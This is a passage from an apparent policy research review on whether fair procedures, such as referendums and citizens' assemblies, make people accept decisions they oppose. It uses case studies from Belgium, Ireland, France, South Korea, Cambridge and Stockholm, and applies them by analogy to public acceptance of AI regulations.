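Many studies of local disputes ask residents about fairness only after they know who won. *Public acceptance of offshore wind power* (2012), for example, reports surveys of people living near two proposed wind farms in the United States. Their satisfaction with the process was related to their satisfaction with the outcome, but each may have influenced the other.

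In *The Resilient Effect of Process on Perceived Fairness and Legitimacy*, Hankinson (2025) describes two survey experiments on where to put wind turbines. He randomly varied whether respondents learned the decision before they judged the permitting process. They considered the process less fair and less legitimate when the state controlled it and the public had little input. This was true whether or not they knew the decision, which suggests that people's views of a process are not just a reaction to winning or losing.

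The process still affected legitimacy only about half as much as getting the preferred outcome did. Procedure mattered much more than in the Swedish experiments, but Hankinson measured legitimacy, which is easier to change than acceptance of an unwelcome decision. His results also suggest that surveys taken after a decision may mostly reflect who won. Researchers who want to know whether a consultation on AI seemed fair should therefore ask people before the government announces the rule.

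Another way to separate the effect of fairness from that of outcomes is to survey the same people more than once. Grimes (2006), in *Organizing consent*, did this during a large land-use dispute and found that judgements of procedural fairness affected both trust in the authority and willingness to accept the decision. The finding supports the second step of the causal chain in a real conflict where people had something at stake. It doesn't show that a government can produce those judgements by changing its procedures. Repeated surveys make it easier to see which opinion came first, but unlike random assignment, they can't rule out every other influence on both.

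### A real referendum in Belgium

Marien and Kern (2017), in *The Winner Takes It All*, studied a restrictive policy that people had to live with. Officials in the Belgian city of Mechelen wanted to sharply reduce through traffic in the Nekkerspoel neighbourhood. Some residents objected that the plan would make it harder to get around. The city let opponents draft a milder alternative and promised to carry out whichever plan won a local referendum. In April 2015, about 26% of eligible residents voted, and 63% of them chose the milder plan.

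The researchers surveyed 483 residents of Nekkerspoel before and after the vote, along with 566 residents of a similar neighbourhood that had no referendum. The second group shows how opinions in the city were changing anyway. Compared with that group, winners became more satisfied with local policy, more trusting of local politicians and more positive about local democracy, the last by almost 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Losers' views did not change significantly on any of the three.

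Marien and Kern found that neither perceived fairness nor people's sense of their own influence could explain the gains among voters. Winners rated the referendum fairer than everyone else did, at 5.18 compared with 4.30 on a scale from 0 to 7. In this real vote, as in the Swedish experiments, the outcome affected how people saw the process.

Losers did not turn against the city after a heated dispute, which is encouraging, but the sample included fewer than 100 of them, too few to rule out modest changes. Support for the city was also lower in Nekkerspoel than in the other neighbourhood before the vote, perhaps because of the dispute, so some of the later improvement may have been a return to normal.

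The case is also a weak test of whether people accept restrictions they oppose, because the people who lost the vote had wanted more restriction, and the residents who had objected to the original plan mostly got their way. An AI equivalent would be a government that proposed a strict compute limit, let developers draft a looser one and adopted that version after a vote. Developers would probably accept the result, but mainly because they had won. In addition, the survey asked about satisfaction with local government, which is broader than willingness to accept the traffic plan.

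Losing a vote can also reduce support for participation itself. *‘You Can’t Always Get What You Want’* (2020), a study of real referendums, found that losers became less supportive of referendums in nearly all cases. A government that repeatedly settles disputes by public vote could gradually lose the support of the people it most needs to persuade.

### Losing more than once

AI restrictions will probably come one after another. Marta may lose her attack code this year, face a pause on new models next year and then pay more for the remaining ones because of a compute limit. Most experiments cover only one decision, so they can't show how people react to several losses in a row.

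Kern, Marien and Muradova (2024), in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, simulated a run of losses with 2,146 people in Ireland. Participants voted in three imaginary referendums, on shortening the wait for a divorce, lowering the voting age and removing an article about women's place in the home from the constitution. After each vote, the researchers told them whether the majority had agreed with them. The researchers made up the results and assigned them at random, so the losers were otherwise similar to the winners.

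After the first vote, losers' acceptance of the decision was 1.79 points lower than winners' on the seven-point scale, which is close to the typical difference in Sweden. Among people who lost the third vote, those who had lost more often before accepted the decision less.

Perceived fairness also fell with each loss. The average rating was 5.82 for people who never lost, 5.62 after one loss, 5.31 after two and 5.09 after three. Everyone had gone through the same procedure, so the outcomes alone must have caused the decline. The total drop of about 0.7 points is enough to cancel out the gain in perceived fairness that participation produced in several of Werner and Marien's experiments.

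Support for the political system held up better. Satisfaction with democracy and trust in political institutions were significantly lower only among people who had lost all three votes, and the differences were small. Trust, for example, was 0.7 points lower on a scale from 0 to 40. These people were also the only ones who had never won, so it is unclear whether the third loss or the lack of any win mattered. If one win is enough to protect support for the system, a concession to security testers on one AI rule might help keep their support when the next rule goes against them. However, the Irish participants experienced their losses within a single survey, while real losses may be years apart.

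### From stated acceptance to compliance

Most of this evidence comes from people reacting to hypothetical decisions. Kim and colleagues chose not to measure acceptance partly because they think compliance is hard to capture in hypothetical scenarios. Kern and colleagues are more confident in such scenarios, citing earlier research in which people reacted similarly to hypothetical and real situations. They also note that their own participants became more frustrated with each loss, even though nothing was at stake.

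The Swedish experiments allow a partial check, because they presented the choice between charity and a celebration both as a vignette and with real money. Getting their way raised students' acceptance by about 3 points in the vignettes and by 0.9 to 1.6 points in the three comparable experiments with real money. The gap in acceptance between winners and losers was therefore roughly two to three times as wide when students only imagined the decision. This comparison is rough, because the vignette comparisons involved fewer than 70 students each and the classes with real money usually discussed the choice first.

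If vignettes exaggerate this gap, the outcome may matter less in real life than most of these experiments suggest. But that doesn't make procedure more effective. Its effect on acceptance was close to zero in the vignettes about money and ranged from −0.2 to 0.4 points with real money.

Even the experiments with real money didn't test compliance, because a student who wanted a celebration could not stop the donation and had no rule to break. The researchers also asked students whether they would comply with the decision or work against it, and got broadly similar results, but this measured only what students said they would do. A test of compliance with AI rules would have to record behaviour, such as whether users who dislike a restriction switch to a model without safeguards, or whether developers report their computing power honestly.

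Vignettes probably also make procedure seem more important than it is in everyday life. Before the Swedish participants learned who had made the decision, they read a list of ways the municipality could make it, which drew their attention to the procedure. Users of an AI model get no such list. Marta may first learn of the ban when the model refuses her request, and she may never find out whether a minister, a company or a citizens' assembly wrote it.

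## Whether an assembly's deliberation persuades people who were not in it

Suppose Marta does find out who wrote the ban on AI-written attack code. A citizens' assembly of 100 people spent several weekends listening to security experts and recommended the ban, and parliament passed it. The assembly's members had a voice in the decision, but Marta and the millions of other people who have to live with the ban did not.

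The assembly could still affect how she responds. She might think the process was fairer because ordinary citizens took part, and accept a ban she still opposes. Or she might change her own view, reasoning that if 100 ordinary people studied the question and favoured a ban, it is probably a good idea.

Greater perceived fairness can make people more willing to accept a decision they oppose, but those who are persuaded to support the decision are no longer on the losing side. Suppose 400 people in a hypothetical town of 1,000 oppose a compute limit, and an assembly's verdict persuades 40 of them to support it. The other 360 may be no more willing to accept the limit than before. If the 40 who switched were the mildest opponents, average acceptance could be lower among the remaining 360 than it was among the original 400.

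The evidence on both effects comes from other policies, such as basic income and climate measures, and applies to AI restrictions only by analogy.

### An experiment in which everybody lost

*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) studied how 1,309 Irish citizens reacted to an assembly they had no part in. Participants read about a basic income scheme that would pay every adult €200 a week, replace most other welfare benefits and raise taxes. They said whether they supported it, then read an imaginary account of how Ireland had reached the opposite decision.

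The researchers used a 3 × 2 design, randomly varying two features of the story to make six versions. There was either no assembly, an assembly that took the participant's side, or one that took the opposite side. Either parliament or voters in a referendum made the final decision. Since participants always lost, the final decision always went against an assembly that agreed with them and followed the recommendation of one that didn't.

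In Marta's case, parliament would pass the ban either way. It would be honouring the assembly's recommendation if the assembly had wanted the ban, and overruling it if the assembly, like Marta, had opposed it.

| Change in the process | Effect on perceived fairness (0 to 10) | Effect on acceptance (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly with an honoured recommendation | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly with an overruled recommendation | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
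| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

The gain of 0.58 is equivalent to about 0.35 points (0.58 × 6 / 10) on the seven-point scale of the Swedish experiments, which is close to their median gain from a direct vote. So an assembly can make people who weren't in it somewhat more willing to accept a decision they dislike, but a referendum had twice the effect in the experiment that found the 0.58 gain.

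An overruled assembly still made the process seem fairer, but this did little to increase acceptance. Germann and colleagues found no sign that losers were less accepting when an assembly was overruled than when there was none. However, *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, a Belgian experiment by van Dijk and Lefevere, found that ignoring a minipublic's advice lowered political support.

An assembly may also raise losers' acceptance less when a referendum follows. By the study's estimates, losers' average acceptance was 5.5 when parliament decided alone and 6.3 when parliament followed an assembly. It was 6.8 after a referendum alone and 7.1 after a referendum that confirmed an assembly's advice. The assembly therefore raised acceptance by about 0.8 points when parliament decided and 0.3 points when a referendum did, though the difference between those gains could be due to chance.

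Participants were equally likely to change their opinion of basic income in all six versions, so the assembly's effect on acceptance doesn't seem to come from changed minds. But the honoured version differed from the overruled one in more than whether the advice was followed, because its participants also learned that a group of well-informed citizens disagreed with them. That could have made them a little less sure of their view without making them switch sides, and people who are less sure may accept defeat more easily.

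### People who distrust politicians

The assembly's effect depended on political trust. Germann and colleagues compared participants who rated their trust in politicians at 5 or below, on a scale from 0 to 10, with those who rated it at 6 or above. The assembly made a clear difference to the low-trust group. The high-trust group found the process just as fair and the decision just as acceptable without an assembly as with one, even when parliament or the voters followed the assembly's advice.

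This resembles the South Korean finding that a citizens' forum mattered most to people with anti-elite attitudes. People who already trust parliament have little need for other citizens to check its work. If the pattern holds for AI, an assembly would do little to persuade opponents who trust politicians but think the rule is wrong.

The assembly had about the same effect on people with strong opinions about basic income as on people with weak ones. This is consistent with the research on moral conviction, because a strong opinion about a welfare scheme isn't necessarily a moral one.

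Ireland is also a favourable place for such a test, because it has held several assemblies on prominent issues and about two thirds of its voters had heard of the one on abortion. Even so, minutes after reading the story, 22% of participants couldn't say whether it had included an assembly. The results were similar among the roughly 40% who remembered the whole process and its outcome.

The imaginary assembly also made only one recommendation, which others either followed or rejected. Real governments often adopt only some of an assembly's proposals, as the French government did with those of its climate convention.

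### When the assembly doesn't mirror the public

A second Irish experiment, in late 2022, tested whether it matters who sits in the assembly. Its 1,308 participants read stories about the same basic income scheme, and the decision again went against what they wanted. This time parliament made the decision in every story, and it followed the assembly's advice whenever there was an assembly. The stories differed in how well the assembly represented the country.

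An assembly that closely mirrored the adult population raised both perceived fairness and acceptance by about 60% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The comparable gain in acceptance was about 30% of a standard deviation in the first experiment. The effect may be larger here because these participants were explicitly told that the assembly was representative.

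Small departures from that ideal greatly reduced the gains in acceptance. When the assembly had five percentage points too many university graduates, the gain shrank by about 70% and was no longer clearly different from zero. A five-point surplus of members who had started out on the other side of the issue cut the gains roughly in half, and a 20-point surplus eliminated them. Graduates minded a surplus of graduates about as much as non-graduates did.

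Biases of this size are common in real assemblies, partly because most people decline the invitation. Only 3% of those invited to the G1000, a large Belgian mini-public, agreed to attend. An invitation to discuss AI would probably appeal most to people who already use it heavily or fear it. Marta could reasonably suspect that those who fear it had outvoted people like her.

Organisers can reduce the problem by selecting members by opinion as well as by age, gender and education. Sipma and Jacobs report in *Representativeness of Deliberative Mini-Publics and Perceived Legitimacy* that the Dutch climate assembly did this. Doing the same for AI would require a good survey of public opinion on the rule before the assembly meets.

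### Whether members seem like ordinary people

People may care about an assembly's composition because they want to see people like themselves in it. In a 2019 survey in Northern Ireland, researchers described an event where 49 residents had spent a day discussing whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom. They asked 1,018 people who hadn't been there how similar the participants were to them in background and experience. The average rating was 6.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.5 for Northern Ireland's politicians.

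Each extra point of perceived similarity went with 0.57 points more willingness to accept the group's conclusions, after accounting for people's own views on leaving the United Kingdom. People rated similarity before they learned the outcome, so disappointment with the result couldn't have lowered those ratings. But someone who likes the idea of citizens' assemblies may both see the members as similar and accept the assembly's conclusions. The survey can't separate that explanation from a real effect of similarity.

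Unionist respondents, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, thought it important to include nationalists, who want to leave it, and nationalist respondents thought the same about unionists. Respondents cared much less about including politicians. They seem to have cared most that the members were ordinary citizens, which would count against reserving seats in an AI assembly for company staff or campaigners.

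This goodwill may partly reflect local circumstances. Northern Ireland had been without a regional government for more than two years, which gave people a reason to look beyond politicians. Már and Gastil's *Do voters trust deliberative minipublics?* found that voters in three US states were, on average, unsure about mini-publics or inclined to distrust them.

*Fair Enough?* (Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of composition using a real assembly that Luxembourg's government had convened on climate policy. Participants in the study received true facts about the assembly's members. Some learned, for example, that 43% of members found politics very interesting, compared with 24% of the population. Others learned that 77% of members put protecting the environment ahead of jobs, while about half the population put the economy first. A control group received none of these facts.

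On average, none of these facts changed people's willingness to accept the recommendations of an assembly like this one. People also weren't significantly more accepting when they learned that their own group had its fair share of seats, which is evidence against the idea that they simply favor members like themselves.

Some subgroups did react. Among people who had been neutral or negative about the assembly, average acceptance was 6.4 out of 10 for those who learned that it had the right share of Luxembourg nationals and 5.9 for those who learned nothing. People who had been enthusiastic became less accepting when they learned of some of the imbalances. But Paulis and colleagues compared many combinations of facts and groups, so a few of these differences could be due to chance.

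Bias mattered less in Luxembourg than in Ireland, perhaps partly because the Luxembourg assembly hadn't yet made its recommendations when people were surveyed. Nobody in that survey had lost anything, whereas everyone surveyed in Ireland had lost and so had a motive to look for flaws.

### Taking the verdict as a cue

Most people don't have time to study subjects like compute limits or pension law. They often adopt the opinion of a party, a friend or an expert, and they could adopt an assembly's too.

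*Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference?* (Sloman, Kupor and Yokum, 2021) reports five studies of this question with 1,359 Americans. Participants read how citizens had changed their minds after three days of briefings and debate, but read nothing about the arguments that had changed them. In the first study, they learned that the citizens' support for "baby bonds", a government savings account for every newborn, had fallen from 43% to 13%. Participants' own support then fell from 5.0 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale.

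Participants in that study gave their opinion before and after reading the result, so some may have changed their answer because they guessed what the researchers expected. The third study avoided this by comparing separate groups. People who read the results were again less favourable to baby bonds, by about 0.8 points, and somewhat less favourable to a higher minimum wage, but their views on immigration and foreign aid were no different. In the fifth study, which covered eight issues, the average shift was only about 0.2 points.

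Other studies have also found that the cue works for some policies and not others. *Mini-publics and public opinion* (Boulianne, 2017) reports this from two Canadian telephone surveys of 400 people each. Saude and Suiter (2025) describe the evidence on publicising assemblies' results as limited and mixed, and warn that publicity may have no effect or even backfire.

Sloman and colleagues found a hint that people who felt more familiar with an issue moved slightly more towards the citizens' view. They had expected people to defer most on unfamiliar subjects, which would have been convenient for regulators, since few people have thought about limits on computing power. Ordinary citizens had more influence than experts in two of the studies, but about the same influence in the fifth.

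Marta would be hard to persuade with a cue. She knows more about attack code than most members of the assembly, so their disagreement gives her little reason to think she is wrong.

### Publishing the reasons

An assembly can also give outsiders its evidence and arguments. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in Oregon, a panel of voters spends four or five days studying an upcoming ballot measure. The panel then writes a one-page statement of its main findings and the arguments on each side, and the state includes the statement in the guide it mails to voters.

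*Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) combines 13 experiments on such panels in five US states, with more than 10,000 respondents. Reading a panel's statement made voters' factual beliefs about the measure more accurate. The gains were similar across most groups, though slightly smaller for ethnic minorities and some income groups.

In *Scaling up Deliberation*, Suiter, Muradova and colleagues tried the same format in Ireland in the two weeks before the 2018 referendum on removing the offence of blasphemy from the constitution. An official convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians had recommended removal five years earlier. The researchers condensed its report to one page and randomly assigned 776 people to read the key findings, the arguments for and against, both, or neither.

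People who read the key findings did better than the control group on three of six factual questions. Adding the opposing arguments weakened these gains, perhaps because it confused readers. But only people who read both reported more sympathy and compassion when thinking about how blasphemy might affect people whose lives were very different from their own.

That result is relevant to moral disagreements about AI, such as whether patients would die because of a pause. Knowing why the other side disagrees might make losing easier to accept. But the study measured knowledge and empathy, not votes or acceptance, so it can't show whether people who lost the referendum were more willing to accept the result.

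An assembly's reasons may also persuade people when its verdict alone doesn't. According to a review of the American panels cited by Suiter and colleagues, showing voters how the panel had voted didn't by itself change their judgements, and the content of the panel's statement mattered more. The baby bonds result suggests that a verdict alone can sometimes be enough, but the panels' readers were deciding how to vote in a real ballot.

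### Hearing from people on the other side

People on the losing side of a decision may also find it easier to accept after hearing from those who wanted it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 181 American workers and three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. The study used AI as part of its method, but none of the proposals concerned AI rules.

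The experiment had a 2 × 2 design. About half the participants first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half used an interactive map of other participants, arranged by how strongly each was likely to support the proposal. They could click on a person to read about their life and hear recordings of them describing relevant experiences. Everyone voted on each proposal and then learned that the decision had gone against them.

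| Effect of seeing the map | Size, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Understanding of how the group reached the decision | 0.77 |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 |
| Willingness to comply with the decision | 0.34 (p = 0.06) |

The map had about half as much effect on willingness to comply as on trust, and the evidence for the effect on compliance is weaker. If the map had no effect on compliance, a difference at least this large would still appear about 6% of the time (p = 0.06). The map had no clear effect on participants' support for the proposals, so the gains in trust don't seem to come from people changing their minds about the proposals.

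These figures are for people who hadn't been interviewed, the group closest to the wider public, although they did get to vote. Among people who had been interviewed, the map raised trust by only 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed people felt more invested in the process and so took losing harder. The interview made people feel more heard, but by itself it had no significant effect on trust or willingness to comply.

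The comparison makes the map look more effective than it would be in practice, because people who didn't see it learned the result but almost nothing about who had voted for it or why. Real governments usually explain their decisions better. The researchers also chose which people appeared on the map so that most seemed to oppose whatever the participant wanted. An honest organiser couldn't do that, and people on the losing side might trust the decision less if they saw that most people on the map agreed with them.

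A German experiment points in a similar direction, but its subjects took part in the discussion themselves. Billen and Bernhard-Rump's *Pluralistic Discussions, Graceful Losers?* describes a simulated online assembly in which 1,552 people discussed euthanasia or alcohol sales for ten days and then voted. Winners accepted the result more readily than losers, but the gap was narrower among people who thought the discussion had included diverse views. That would be a reason for an AI assembly to publish the testimony of people like Marta along with that of the experts who disagreed with her.

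### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks outsiders have no good reason to do what an assembly recommends. In a democracy, citizens should be able to see the laws they live under as their own. The members of an assembly can do this because they have heard the evidence and argued about it, but everyone else gets only the conclusion. If they accept it because the assembly said so, they are deferring blindly to people they didn't choose and can't vote out.

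Lafont also rejects the reply that the members are a cross-section of the public. They may start out that way, but they change their minds as they learn, and the better the deliberation works, the less they resemble the public. By the end, a majority of the assembly may want something that a majority of the public opposes.

Defenders of assemblies answer that outsiders have reasons for this trust, much as a patient can sensibly rely on a doctor without going through medical training. Outsiders can know that a lottery chose the members, that the members had no career to protect and that they heard from both sides. On this view, a member who changes their mind after hearing the evidence does what the outsider would probably have done in their place.

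Other defenders want assemblies to inform public debate instead of replacing it. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that news coverage and advocates can carry a representative assembly's reasons to the wider public, where those reasons should have some influence. Ársælsson and Gastil point out that the American panels take no authority away from voters, who read the panel's statement and then decide for themselves.

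Experiments can't settle this dispute, because they show only what people accept, while Lafont's claim is about what people have reason to accept. The participants who turned against baby bonds after reading only poll results did roughly what Lafont warns about. People on the losing side in the Irish experiments deferred less, because they became more willing to live with a decision without having to adopt the assembly's opinion.

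Publishing the reasons is the better answer to Lafont, but it would be harder for some AI rules than for basic income or blasphemy. An assembly on attack code or biological weapons might need to hear evidence that would help an attacker if it became public. Marta would then have to accept part of the case for the ban without seeing the evidence.

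## What happened when other restrictive policies were put to public deliberation

Most experiments on assemblies ask people to react to an imaginary decision. Only real cases can show whether a government keeps its promise to follow the public's advice and what the losing side does afterwards. Four are useful comparisons for AI: climate measures in France, two nuclear reactors in South Korea, genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a road charge in Stockholm.

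None of these cases concerns AI or has a control group, so they can show what is possible and what can go wrong, but not how much difference participation made.

### The French Citizens' Convention for Climate

In late 2018, "yellow vest" protesters began occupying roundabouts across France. They objected to a planned rise in the carbon tax, a lower speed limit that mainly affected rural roads, and tax cuts for the rich. President Emmanuel Macron responded in part by announcing a citizens' assembly to find socially just ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% between 1990 and 2030. Many of the assembly's proposals were restrictive. It wanted to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h, make owners renovate energy-wasting homes, ban advertising for the most polluting products, and ban domestic flights where a train could make the trip within four hours (Courant, 2021,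 *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*).

The organisers began with 300,000 random phone numbers and chose about 150 people to match the population in age, gender, education, location and type of job, but didn't select for opinions on climate. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues report in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (2022) that the members were more concerned about the environment and more trusting of other people than the public was. The members met for seven three-day sessions over nine months.

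On paper, the members had unusual power. Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight to the government to carry out. In return, he wanted measures ready to become law, so a team of lawyers helped the members draft them.

In June 2020, the members approved 149 measures and rejected only one, a cut in the working week from 35 to 28 hours. They voted on blocks of up to 13 measures. Almost every block won at least 85% of the vote, though the lower speed limit got only 60%. Giraudet and colleagues think block voting inflated these figures, because members couldn't reject one measure without rejecting the rest of its block.

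The assembly's members refused to deal with the carbon tax, which had helped start the protests, so their deliberation couldn't make it more acceptable. At the first session, 72 of the 136 who answered a survey supported a higher carbon tax. At the second, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion of the tax, saying they were not there to make up for the government's failures. The assembly never discussed it again, and by the end 57% of those who voted favoured waiting five years before discussing any increase.

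Macron accepted 146 of the 149 measures and vetoed three, including the speed limit and a 4% tax on corporate dividends. Ministers and parliament then changed or dropped many of the others. Estimates of how many survived vary widely. Courant counted the measures in the government's bill and executive orders in mid-2021. *Climate law analysis*, by the climate consultancy Carbone 4, gives a more generous count of partly adopted measures. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) covers the longer-term results.

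| Count | Adopted unchanged | Changed or partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courant | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Carbone 4 | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% | 29% |

In all three counts, the government adopted only a small minority of the proposals unchanged. Averchenkova and colleagues also found that it favoured proposals based on incentives over those based on regulation. The bill that Courant examined left out the advertising ban and a tax on heavy cars. So the restrictive proposals were the least likely to survive. This matters because Germann and colleagues found that when an assembly's advice was overruled, holding the assembly did little to make the decision more acceptable to people who lost out.

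### How the French reacted

The members had far more say than any ordinary consultation offers, but they still lost part of what they had asked for. In February 2021, they rated the government's response from 0 to 10. The average was 3.3 for the follow-up in general and 2.5 for whether it would allow France to meet the 40% target fairly. Giraudet and colleagues suspect that some members gave zeros as a protest, since about 20 ballots had zeros on question after question. But removing 20 zeros from the 96 ballots behind the first rating only raises the average to 3.3 × 96 / 76 = 4.2. The members were angry about the broken promise, but they still gave assemblies an average of 7.6 for their ability to improve democratic life.

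The wider public supported most of the proposals. Elabe's *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, qu’en pensent les Français ?* (2020), a poll of 1,000 people taken days after the final vote, found 83% support for the dividend tax and 80% for the advertising ban, but only 31% for the lower speed limit. Public opinion could therefore explain Macron's veto of the speed limit but not of the tax.

Support was lower among the people who would bear more of the cost.

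| Proposal | Everyone | People less affected | People more affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory home renovation | 63% | 74% (tenants) | 57% (owners) |
| Higher penalty on polluting cars | 54% | 68% (never drive) | 51% (drive weekly) |
| Motorway limit of 110 km/h | 31% | 55% (never drive) | 27% (drive weekly) |

The same assembly had proposed all three measures, so its involvement can't explain why one was twice as popular as another. Drivers disliked the speed limit regardless of who recommended it. Elabe also asked homeowners what would make compulsory renovation acceptable to them, and 70% chose interest-free loans and subsidies. This suggests that many wanted a better outcome, but it doesn't show that they were indifferent to a fairer process, because that wasn't among the options.

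There is little sign that the assembly changed people's minds. Giraudet and colleagues surveyed one sample of about 1,000 people before the proposals were published and another several months afterwards, and support was about the same in both. But most people could not have taken a cue from the assembly, because only 42% had heard of it even in the second survey.

Views of the process were mixed. In Elabe's poll, 60% thought the assembly could legitimately make proposals on behalf of the French people. But in the second survey by Giraudet and colleagues, 74% of those who knew about the assembly doubted that its members were representative. Vernaillen's *French Citizens want a referendum on climate measures* cites an Odoxa poll in which 73% thought only a small part of the proposals would take effect.

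The same poll found that 81% wanted a referendum on the most important proposals. The members could have asked for one, but they voted against holding one on any of their technical measures. Some thought the public was less informed than they were or would use the vote to punish Macron, and others dreaded having to campaign. They turned down the procedure that had raised losers' acceptance most in the Irish experiment. A referendum might also have made it harder for the government to weaken the proposals.

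The pollsters didn't ask opponents of any measure whether they would accept it as law, so these polls can't show whether the process led anyone to accept a rule they disliked.

### South Korea's two reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to scrap two nuclear reactors near Ulsan, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The Japanese research institute IDE-JETRO (2018) reports that the reactors were already 28.8% complete and that public opinion was divided. Moon handed the decision to a public deliberation, and construction stopped for three months while it took place. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reports that the company building the reactors expected the delay to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million).

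VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* reports that the organisers interviewed 20,006 people by phone and invited 500 to deliberate. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies, 478 people came to an orientation in September and then received a 70-page book. In it, the organising committee explained the process and the science, and each side of the dispute wrote a chapter making its own case. The deliberation ended with a three-day meeting in October, and 471 people voted.

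The panel was formally advisory, but Moon had promised beforehand to accept its decision, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2017). His promise was easier to keep than Macron's because the Korean panel chose between two options, while the French assembly produced 149 proposals that ministers could adopt in part, rewrite or postpone.

The South Korean panel voted by 59.5% to 40.5% to finish two reactors that were already under construction. NucNet's *Construction Set to Resume as South Korea Commission Votes in Favour* (2017) reports that 53.2% of the panel also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The panel therefore rejected a ban on the two projects but supported gradually restricting the industry.

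Moon accepted the result and asked supporters of his pledge to respect it too, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. He gave up a campaign promise on the panel's advice, which is good evidence that a government can honour a recommendation it dislikes. It tells us less about whether ordinary opponents of the reactors accepted the result, because Moon had promised to accept the verdict, had his credibility to protect, and could still pursue his wider plan to phase out nuclear power.

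The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticises the process for allowing too little time and giving too little weight to people living near the plant, some of whom had become more worried after a nearby earthquake. A national lottery will always give few seats to people who live near any one site, although they have the most at stake.

As in the Belgian traffic referendum, the losing side had wanted more restriction. If the panel had voted to scrap the reactors, the losers would have included the builders, their workers and local people whose livelihoods depended on the project. Nobody knows how they would have reacted, but their reaction would have been a much better test of the claim.

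### The Cambridge review board

In 1976, Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists transfer genes from one organism to another. Critics feared the work might endanger public health. After two crowded hearings, the Cambridge city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The moratorium covered only experiments that needed the two highest levels of physical containment under federal guidelines. The council later extended it by four months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports.

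The city set up a board of residents to study the risks while the moratorium was in force. Its members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, according to Cambridge Day, and none had done research in biology. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. With only seven or eight members, depending on the account, the board was too small to mirror the city's population, as modern citizens' assemblies try to do.

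The board could only advise the council, which made the final decision. The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead if scientists followed the federal safety guidelines and a few extra local rules. The council made these recommendations law in February 1977 (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*), replacing a temporary ban with a milder but lasting restriction.

The leading opponents were not persuaded. Dalton writes in *DNA, Eventually* that at the meeting where the board delivered its verdict, the Harvard biologist George Wald calmly explained why he still opposed the research, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci was annoyed that the council had extended the ban by 30 days instead of the 90 he had proposed. Accounts differ on whether Vellucci changed his mind. Cambridge Day includes him among the councillors who passed the law, but *Town Gown Relations*, a student newspaper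 article from June 1977, says the council approved the board's report over his objections. The student article is more likely to be right, since it dates from a few months after the vote.

Harvard lost too, because it now had to follow local rules as well as federal ones. It kept building its laboratory but lobbied for the federal government to control the standards for DNA research. The Harvard Crimson attributes much of this lobbying to the university's friction with Cambridge. Harvard seems to have complied with the city's decision without accepting that the city should make it, which in the terms used for AI rules is compliance without perceived legitimacy.

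### Stockholm's trial and referendum

To reduce traffic, Stockholm charged drivers €1 to €2 each time they entered or left the inner city, up to €6 a day, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges – five years on*.

Stockholm planned its congestion charge without a mini-public and, at first, without asking voters. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* explains that the small Green party demanded a trial in exchange for supporting a Social Democratic national government. Most of the public opposed the charge, and the city's Social Democratic mayor had promised not to introduce one. The dispute made attitudes even more negative. Opponents then pushed for a referendum, which gave residents the power to end the charge after trying it.

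The trial ran from January to July 2006, and the city voted seven weeks later. About 53% chose to keep the charge, which became permanent in August 2007. Some neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, and the result was less favourable once the wider county was counted. Commuters can be subject to a city's rule without having a vote there.

Support for Stockholm's congestion charge rose during the trial. Just before the trial began, a poll found that 43% of the city's voters supported the charge, according to the Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020). The last poll during the trial put support at 54%, according to ACCESS Magazine. The 11-point increase is approximate because the polls seem to have covered different areas. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that support eventually passed two thirds of the population.

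This suggests a rival explanation, that people come to accept restrictions because they get used to living with them. Congestion fell sharply, and people could see the difference on their own streets. Opinion improved even though the trial began with a broken promise and without public consent, conditions under which procedural justice theory would predict resistance. Most of the improvement up to the referendum came before anyone had voted.

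Evidence from other cities points the same way. T&E, a European transport campaign group, notes in *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* that opposition to London's charge was strongest before it started and largely faded once it worked. Edinburgh held its vote before introducing a charge, and a clear majority rejected the proposal. But the three cities differed in traffic, politics and charges, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

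Participation may still have helped in Stockholm. People may have found the charge easier to put up with because they knew that the trial would end and that they could vote against it. The referendum may also have settled the argument and allowed support to keep growing afterwards. In this case, we can't separate these effects from those of experiencing the charge. A better test would compare a trial followed by a vote with a trial that the government makes permanent without one.

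Although support grew, the polls don't show whether the remaining opponents, still up to a third of the population, had become any more willing to accept the policy.

### Assemblies and national climate plans

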